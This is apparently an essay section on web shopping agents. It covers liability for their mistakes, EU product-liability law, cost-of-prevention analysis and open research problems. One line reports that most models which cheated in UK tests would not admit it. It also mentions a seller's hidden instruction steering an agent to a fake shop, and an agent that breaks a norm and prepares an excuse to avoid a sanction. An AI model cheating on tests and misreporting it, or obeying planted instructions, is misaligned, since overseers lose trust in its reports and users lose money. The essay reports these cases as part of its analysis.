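But perhaps no human at the supermarket saw the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew or believed, and let the trades stand. On that approach, a checkout could accept an absurd order and the supermarket could truthfully say that nobody noticed. But the trading programs always responded to the same input in the same way, so a court might reason differently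 about a language model, which may not.

### Injuries are different from lost money

The EU has updated its law on defective products, the Product Liability Directive, to cover software, including AI systems, even those that run on a remote server. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

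The directive won't help Sam recover the 900 euros. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Sam would therefore have to rely on his contract with the provider and on national law.

Jane is in a much stronger position. Suppose the agent overlooks "kapi" on a label and buys the curry paste, and Jane ends up in hospital. She can claim compensation from the provider as the manufacturer of the agent. If the defect was in the language model, she may also have a claim against its developer as the manufacturer of a component. Each would be liable for the full amount, so she could collect it from whichever is easier to reach and leave them to divide the cost.

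The directive also helps her with evidence. A court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the provider refuses. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its role in her injury, she can succeed by showing that these are likely. The provider can't use its terms of service to avoid liability, and its liability would not shrink if a seller's misleading description had also contributed to the injury.

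She would still have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which is hard because people don't expect an agent to read every label correctly. A provider that advertises its agent as suitable for people with allergies would have more trouble defending the mistake than one that warns users to check labels themselves, although a warning wouldn't excuse every defect.

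The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If Sam used an agent written by volunteers, Jane couldn't use the directive against them. The exemption protects the kind of user-controlled agent that Kapoor and colleagues want to encourage, but leaves bystanders with less protection.

### Who could have prevented the 900-euro payment?

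Existing law will probably leave Sam with most of the loss unless the provider or the supermarket agrees to refund him. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a test for whether such a result makes sense. As a starting point, a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that gives them a reason to avoid it next time.

The inequality for deciding when to ask Sam a question, *p* × *L* × *q* > *c*, also applies to deciding whether a precaution is worth taking, if *q* is the share of mistakes it prevents and *c* is its burden. Since a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, American courts have used a similar comparison to decide whether someone was careless.

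Suppose one order in 10,000 goes wrong like Sam's and the whole 900 euros is lost. The expected loss is then 0.09 euros per order. The other numbers in this table are also invented, to illustrate the differences.

| Precaution | Cost per order | Share prevented | Expected saving per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam reads every basket before payment | €0.50 | 60% | €0.054 |
| The provider's software compares the total with his limit | €0.002 | 99% | €0.089 |
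| The supermarket queries orders ten times larger than usual | €0.01 | 90% | €0.081 |
| The bank queries unusual payments | €0.04 | 30% | €0.027 |

Making Sam pay for all the agent's mistakes wouldn't make him check every basket, and it shouldn't, because checking would cost more than five times as much as it saved, even if he caught every mistake. He might switch to a more careful provider, but he can't easily tell which providers have a reliable limit.

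The provider can prevent this mistake at the lowest cost. Over ten million orders, its check would cost 20,000 euros and save users about 890,000 euros. If the provider has no liability, it saves money by skipping the check, and its users bear the losses.

The supermarket's check is worthwhile on its own but adds little once the provider has one, because both catch mostly the same mistakes. The supermarket is in a better position to reduce the damage afterwards. If Sam complains before anyone packs the food, cancelling costs almost nothing, but by the next morning the supermarket may have to throw away several kilos of herbs. Sam should therefore bear any loss he could have avoided by complaining promptly.

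The bank is poorly placed to catch the mistake, because it doesn't know what Sam asked for and 900 euros isn't an unusual amount for a household to spend. The model developer could train its model to misread fewer recipes, but training wouldn't be as easy or dependable as comparing two numbers. The provider could reasonably pay Sam and then recover some of the money from the developer under their contract, since the two companies can negotiate over the risk and Sam can't.

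The answer changes if something else caused the payment:

| Cause of the 900-euro loss | Cheapest to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Sam raised his limit to 1,000 euros and asked for "plenty of food" | Sam |
| Sam approved the basket without reading it | Sam, or the provider if the prompt was vague or one of dozens |
| The shop's page showed 45 euros but charged 900 | Supermarket |
| A thief stole Sam's password from the provider | Provider |
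| A seller's hidden instruction made the agent order from a fake shop | Provider and supermarket |

### User, provider or both?

The case for user liability is strongest when the agent stays within its instructions. Sam chose to use an agent, he benefits from the time it saves, and only he knows what he meant. If somebody else always paid, he would have less reason to set a sensible limit. He could also order food for a large party, serve it, and then claim he had wanted dinner for two. Small providers might have to close if they had to pay for a few expensive mistakes, leaving the market to the platforms.

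Provider liability makes more sense when the software itself fails. The provider can fix the fault for everyone at once, usually has the logs of what happened, and can spread the cost of rare losses over many customers. Sam would pay a slightly higher subscription instead of occasionally losing 900 euros. But careful users would subsidize reckless ones, and a provider might protect itself by constantly asking users for confirmation. The studies of approval fatigue suggest that this could make users worse at spotting the mistakes that matter.

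Shared liability is appealing because several parties often contribute to the same loss. It needn't weaken the provider's incentives much. In the example, adding the check would save the provider money even if it paid only 3% of each loss. But many users never complain. If only one in ten did, the provider's share would have to be above about 22% for the check to save it money. Splitting every loss also means arguing about percentages, and the legal fees can easily exceed 900 euros.

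A fixed rule for each kind of mistake would be cheaper to apply than dividing every loss case by case. The provider should refund any payment that breaks a limit the user has set, without the user having to prove how it happened. The user should bear the cost of disappointing choices within those limits, such as overpriced olive oil, unless the provider was steering the agent. The shop should pay for errors on its own pages. Banks should keep refunding customers whose passwords have been stolen, and should be able to recover the money from a provider that leaked them. Only harder cases, such as a seller's hidden instruction to the agent, would then require deciding how much of the loss each party bears.

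Providers could get around this rule by suggesting a limit of 5,000 euros during set-up. Most people would click "accept", and almost no mistake would then exceed the limit. So the rule should count only limits that users have actively chosen, and the law should set a low default for everybody else.

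## Which research problems have been solved, and which remain open?

Liability is one of many problems researchers have listed for web agents. Four research agendas published between 2021 and 2026 help show what has changed, especially because two of them predate ChatGPT.

In 2021, Kirrane concluded that research on agents like Pete's and Lucy's still needed a reference architecture to connect theory with practice, a better understanding of requirements such as privacy and trust, and benchmarks.

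In 2022, Kampik and colleagues focused on norms, meaning the duties, rights and prohibitions that apply to members of a group. They described six challenges, such as enforcing norms and reconciling contradictory ones, and graded each by maturity. "Nascent" problems needed basic research, "developing" ones needed basic research with immediate practical potential, and "practical" ones mainly needed engineering.

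In 2025, Bonatti and colleagues listed nine challenges for agents like Sam's:

- accountability and liability
- explanations and provenance
- combining data from different sources
- communication and negotiation between agents
- security, privacy and policies
- trust and delegation
- involving the user at the right moments
- improving with experience
- alignment with the user

In their 2026 survey, Petrova and colleagues compared three generations of agents and identified seven problems that persisted across all three: identities that last only as long as a task, finding other agents, paying for services, reputations that a dishonest agent can reset, tool descriptions that a model may misread, consent along chains of delegation, and liability.

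The lists overlap a lot, but each leaves something out. The nine challenges include neither benchmarks nor sanctions. Only Petrova and colleagues treat payment as a main problem. They argue that the Semantic Web failed to spread partly because nobody earned money by maintaining its vocabularies.

### What have language models largely solved?

The clearest success is reading websites that have no special markup. In the nekuda trials, agents usually succeeded even when they had to work from screenshots or a page's code. Language models have also largely removed the need to state goals in a formal language.

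Combining data from unfamiliar sources is partly solved. A model can usually tell that one shop's "capsicum" is another shop's "pepper", even if no one has linked the two words. But the best agents on WebArena-Pro still did worse when a task involved more than one site.

This progress had a drawback. Petrova and colleagues point out that when a language model reads a tool's description, nothing proves that it understood what the tool's author meant. Suppose a supermarket offers agents a tool called "hold delivery slot". The model may assume that holding a slot is free when the supermarket charges three euros. The Semantic Web's formal descriptions were meant to prevent such misunderstandings.

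Petrova and colleagues expect developers to restore some of this precision through signed tool descriptions and software that checks conditions before and after each use. They predict that by 2028, at least half of the publicly registered servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, will require signed descriptions. A signature would prove who wrote the description, but the model could still misread it. The checks would help Sam more, because they could stop the agent when a "free" slot adds three euros to the total.

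### Which problems have working prototypes?

Kirrane grouped five requirements under the heading "code of conduct". By 2021, researchers had developed access control, encryption and anonymization techniques for linked data, but had not applied them directly to web agents. The table shows the progress made on each requirement.

| Requirement | What it asks of an agent | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
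| Identification | Others can verify the agent and the person it represents | Early use: Cloudflare checks signed requests, but proofs of what the user authorized are mostly drafts and pilots |
| Security | It protects resources against accidental or deliberate misuse | Prototypes: SPIDES stopped every attack in its test, but websites would have to label their text |
| Privacy | It respects the privacy of its user and of everyone it deals with | Prototypes for Sam's data, but little that Jane could use |
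| Trust | It doesn't knowingly pass on false information | Uneven: most models that cheated in the UK's July tests wouldn't admit it |
| Ethics | It does no harm, uses few scarce resources and behaves predictably | Little: software could stop an agent from hoarding delivery slots, but it is unclear who should set the rule |

Several of the nine challenges also belong in the prototype group. Aryan and Ekaputra's small system can answer questions about why a coding agent acted, ARIEL selects which data requests to refer to its user, and language models can translate some written rules into logic. But the evidence comes mostly from imitation websites, surveys and invented data. It shows that the methods can work, but gives much less indication of how well they would handle millions of real orders.

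The reference architecture that Kirrane wanted doesn't seem to exist yet. Kirrane (2025) repeated all three requests from 2021 in a talk, *Knowledge Graph-based AI for Self-determination*, and described trust as relatively unexplored in distributed usage control. For example, Sam's agent still can't check whether the supermarket deleted the note about Jane's allergy.

### Where has there been little progress?

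Research on consent along a chain of agents, like research on liability and usage control, has made very little progress. Petrova and colleagues found no built-in way to pass on consent in Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol. Even if each agent passed on only limited authority, Sam would have to foresee the whole chain when he starts the task. He might agree to let the grocer know about the allergy without realizing that the grocer's agent will consult a delivery company's agent in another country. Asking him at every handover would respect his wishes better but add to approval fatigue.

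Three other problems need a closer look: testing trust and accountability together, enforcing norms between agents with different owners, and learning about a user without overreacting to a single event.

### A shared test of trust and accountability

Kirrane mainly had in mind benchmarks for performance and scalability, and suggested building on existing tests of linked-data software, such as the Berlin SPARQL Benchmark, which measures how quickly databases answer queries. Query speed doesn't show whether a system can identify who is to blame for a mistake like Sam's shrimp paste.

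AgentDojo tests resistance to attacks and ST-WebAgentBench counts broken rules, so Petrova and colleagues overstate the gap when they say that recent benchmarks do not yet capture security, economics or governance. However, each benchmark uses its own tasks, so the results can't be combined.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of its orders, follows the rules in 90% and leaves an accurate record of 85%. If these figures come from separate tests, even on similar orders, the share of orders that meet all three conditions could be anywhere in this range:

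0.80 + 0.90 + 0.85 − 2 = 0.55 ≤ share ≤ 0.80

At the lower end, no order fails in more than one way, so 45% of orders fail. At the upper end, every broken rule and bad record occurs in an order the agent also failed to complete. Sam would find an agent at the upper end much more useful, but only a test that scores the same orders on all three conditions can distinguish the two cases.

Accountability matters most when something has gone wrong, so a good benchmark would also include failures with a known cause. For the shrimp paste, its designers could plant three different faults:

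| Planted fault | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The label says "kapi" and the agent overlooks it | The agent |
| The supermarket substitutes another paste after the order | The supermarket |
| Sam's graph doesn't mention Jane's allergy | Sam's data |

Investigators would then get only the records Sam could obtain and try to identify the cause of each fault. The score would be the share of faults they trace correctly, reported with how often they blame the wrong party. With only the provider's log, they would probably do badly, since people missed most of the altered logs in the study by Dai and colleagues.

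Existing proposals cover parts of such a test. Google's *Contextual Integrity for AI Agents* describes a workshop on measuring whether agents share data in ways that fit the social norms of each situation. For example, an agent would pass if it told a grocer about a user's allergy, but not if it told an advertiser. Paul Groth and others gave a talk in May 2026 on using the quality of explanations to measure an AI system's performance. Such a measure would need a safeguard against convincing but unfaithful explanations. The test's designers could provide one by planting faults, since they would then know the right answer.

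A harder obstacle is that the agendas define trust differently. Kirrane treats it mainly as honesty. Bonatti and colleagues link it to how much freedom a user or organization grants an agent, and Petrova and colleagues link it to lasting identities and reputations. An agent could score well on a benchmark built on one of these definitions and still fail by the others. Laboratory tests also cannot establish whether a provider would actually pay Sam a refund. At most, they could check whether he would have the evidence to ask for one.

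### Norms and sanctions between agents

Kampik and colleagues give the example of a vaccination centre, where each agent that joins takes on a role, such as physician or patient's assistant, and its duties. The physician's agent has to follow an order of priority and may not favour relatives. If a dose is about to expire and the only person available is a relative, the agent may decide that wasting the dose would be worse, break the rule, and prepare a defence to avoid a sanction.

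Enforcement requires detecting a violation, hearing the excuse, deciding whether it is good enough, and imposing a sanction that matters to whoever is responsible. A single clinic can do all this for its own agents, but this is much harder when each agent has a different owner.

Take the agent that reserves five delivery slots for Sam and cancels four at the last minute. If *g* is the benefit of breaking the norm, *d* the probability that the supermarket detects it and *S* the cost of the sanction, breaking the norm doesn't pay when:

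*d* × *S* > *g*

Suppose the spare slots are worth 2 euros to Sam, and the supermarket recognizes hoarding only 40% of the time because an ordinary change of plans looks similar. The sanction then has to cost Sam more than 5 euros to deter him. If his agent can open a new account for 1 euro, a ban costs him only 1 euro. His expected loss is 0.40 euros, so hoarding still pays.

An agent can escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity, which Petrova and colleagues call "whitewashing". Older reputation systems for software agents relied on lasting identities, but many of today's agents exist only for one task. Tying reputation to a permanent identity would prevent whitewashing, but it would also help companies track users. As a compromise, a credential could give each person only one lasting pseudonym per shop. A supermarket could then recognize a repeat offender without learning what the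 same person does at the pharmacy.

A deposit works without any reputation. If the supermarket kept a 6-euro deposit whenever it recognized hoarding, a hoarder would lose 2.40 euros on average. But the supermarket would sometimes mistake a customer who has fallen ill for a hoarder, so it would need a fair way to hear excuses. It also shouldn't be the only judge, because it keeps the money.

Who bears the sanction also matters. The agent has nothing to lose. Kampik and colleagues also ask how to deal with agents that aren't rational, which may include a language model that ignores a penalty it has read about. Sam may not know that the agent hoards slots, and blocking every agent from the same provider would punish users who did nothing wrong. Charging the provider for each violation is more promising, because the provider can change the software.

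Norms also need to change over time. Kampik and colleagues describe three arrangements and how far research on each had come by 2022:

- An outside body observes the agents and revises the norms. Researchers had tried this for individual norms, but not for a whole consistent set.
- Agents propose changes and an outside body decides. This was still an open problem.
- Agents propose changes and the participants decide among themselves. Only preliminary work existed, with software agents in a supporting role.

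They warn that norms could swing back and forth, or change faster than the people in charge can evaluate them. If supermarkets adjusted their deposits automatically and agents adjusted their bookings in response, customers might face different rules every day.

### Learning from Sam's heartburn

Sam's agent has to use its note about green curry and heartburn without concluding from one bad evening that green curry will always give him heartburn. Bonatti and colleagues ask how an agent should capture, represent, store and use such a history, but do not propose a method.

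Probability theory provides a starting point. Suppose green curry causes heartburn in 2% of people like Sam. They get it after half of their green curries, while everyone else gets it after 5% of dinners of any kind. Each new dinner changes the odds that Sam is sensitive:

new odds = old odds × P(result if sensitive) / P(result if not sensitive)

Heartburn after a green curry multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. A green curry without heartburn multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

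| Sam's experience with green curry | Probability that he is sensitive |
|---|---|
| None yet | 2% |
| Heartburn once | 17% |
| Heartburn once, then a curry without it | 10% |
| Heartburn twice | 67% |
| Heartburn three times | 95% |

How much evidence the agent needs before it excludes a food depends on the harm a mistake could cause. After one bad evening, the agent might mention the heartburn when Sam next considers a green curry, but it shouldn't remove the dish from his options. If it did, he would eat fewer green curries and the agent would rarely see evidence that it was wrong. The learning component in Kirrane's architecture might even suggest trying the dish again, which is reasonable for mild heartburn but would be reckless for Jane's shellfish allergy. A single allergic reaction should be enough for the agent to exclude shellfish until a doctor says otherwise.

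The calculation also assumes that the agent is considering the right cause. Green curry may give Sam heartburn, but the same evening also fits coconut milk, eating late or Jane's visits as the cause. A knowledge graph can store all these possibilities, but it doesn't determine which to test. The agent should keep the details of the evening, such as the ingredients and the time, to compare with later dinners.

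A user's reasons for refusing something also matter. Sam refused cauliflower rice because it was a special occasion. An agent that recorded only the refusal might stop offering the dish on ordinary evenings, when he would have accepted it.

Systems like EpisTwin and Google's Spark can already store or look up a user's history, but generalizing from it is harder. For example, some of ARIEL's errors involved recipients that had appeared only once or twice before. In *Personal Agents and Conversational Memory*, An and Gentile question even basic recall, asking whether an agent really "remembers" what a person said and whether agents can capture such memories meaningfully.

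Companies can draw conclusions about Sam as well. A peer reviewer of a longer version of Bonatti and colleagues' proposal asked how the design would handle what a service infers from patterns in a user's data. If Sam orders antacids after every curry, the supermarket may conclude that he has a stomach problem. He can correct the note in his own graph, but he may never learn what the supermarket concluded.

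### What did the TAPAI workshop publish?

The nine challenges came out of the January 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, and some of its participants organized a follow-up workshop that November. According to TAPAI's *Trust, Autonomy and Accountability in PKG-Based Agentic AI* (2025), where PKG stands for personal knowledge graph, the participants planned to write a joint manifesto with answers to the main research questions, along with design recommendations, with position papers to follow. None of these had appeared on the workshop's website by December 2025.

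A second workshop took place in Dubrovnik in May 2026. TAAPAAI Workshop's *Trust, Autonomy and Accountability in PKG-Based Agentic AI* (2026) says the first attracted about 20 people, and again lists a manifesto as an expected outcome. The website still had no manifesto in June. Unlike the first workshop, the second produced proceedings. TAAPAAI's *Preface* (2026) reports that the organizers accepted six of ten submissions. One of the six describes Aryan and Ekaputra's prototype. The workshops have produced some research but not yet the planned shared agenda.

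### Where do the agendas disagree?

Researchers disagree about how strictly an agent should follow rules. Bonatti and colleagues want an agent to act only within permissions its user has explicitly granted, while Kampik and colleagues allow it to break a norm if it has a good enough reason. The two positions fit different kinds of rules. Sam's ban on sharing his glucose readings should hold however good the agent's reason for sharing them, because he can't undo a disclosure. An emergency, however, can justify breaking a supermarket's rule against late cancellations.

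There is also disagreement about autonomy. Bonatti and colleagues write that agents should ideally act "maximally autonomously", though users must still be able to guide them. The reviewer of their longer paper wanted users to be able to adjust autonomy to the task and their own comfort. That would suit Sam better, since he lets his agent handle a 45-euro grocery order on its own but not his medical data. The same reviewer found the challenge of accountability and liability so general that it could apply to almost any system. That criticism seems fair, because Bonatti and colleagues say that someone must determine who is responsible but don't explain how.

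Researchers disagree most about where progress will come from. The organizers of the 2026 workshop call personal knowledge graphs "the obvious substrate" for trustworthy agents. Petrova and colleagues consider the Semantic Web's traditional vocabularies too rigid for practical use and expect more from standards bodies, regulators and payment companies.

Recent events mostly support Petrova and colleagues. Payment mandates and the Personal Agent Protocol both came from large companies, while the evidence for personal knowledge graphs still comes from small tests. However, in their survey they expected the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026, and the first of these now start in December 2027.

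Even so, the Semantic Web's failure is weaker evidence against a personal graph than it may seem. The Semantic Web needed millions of website owners to annotate their pages and agree on vocabularies. Sam's graph only has to describe one person's life, and a language model can do most of the writing. He would need to agree on vocabularies with others only for the data his agent exchanges, such as an order, an allergy or a spending limit.
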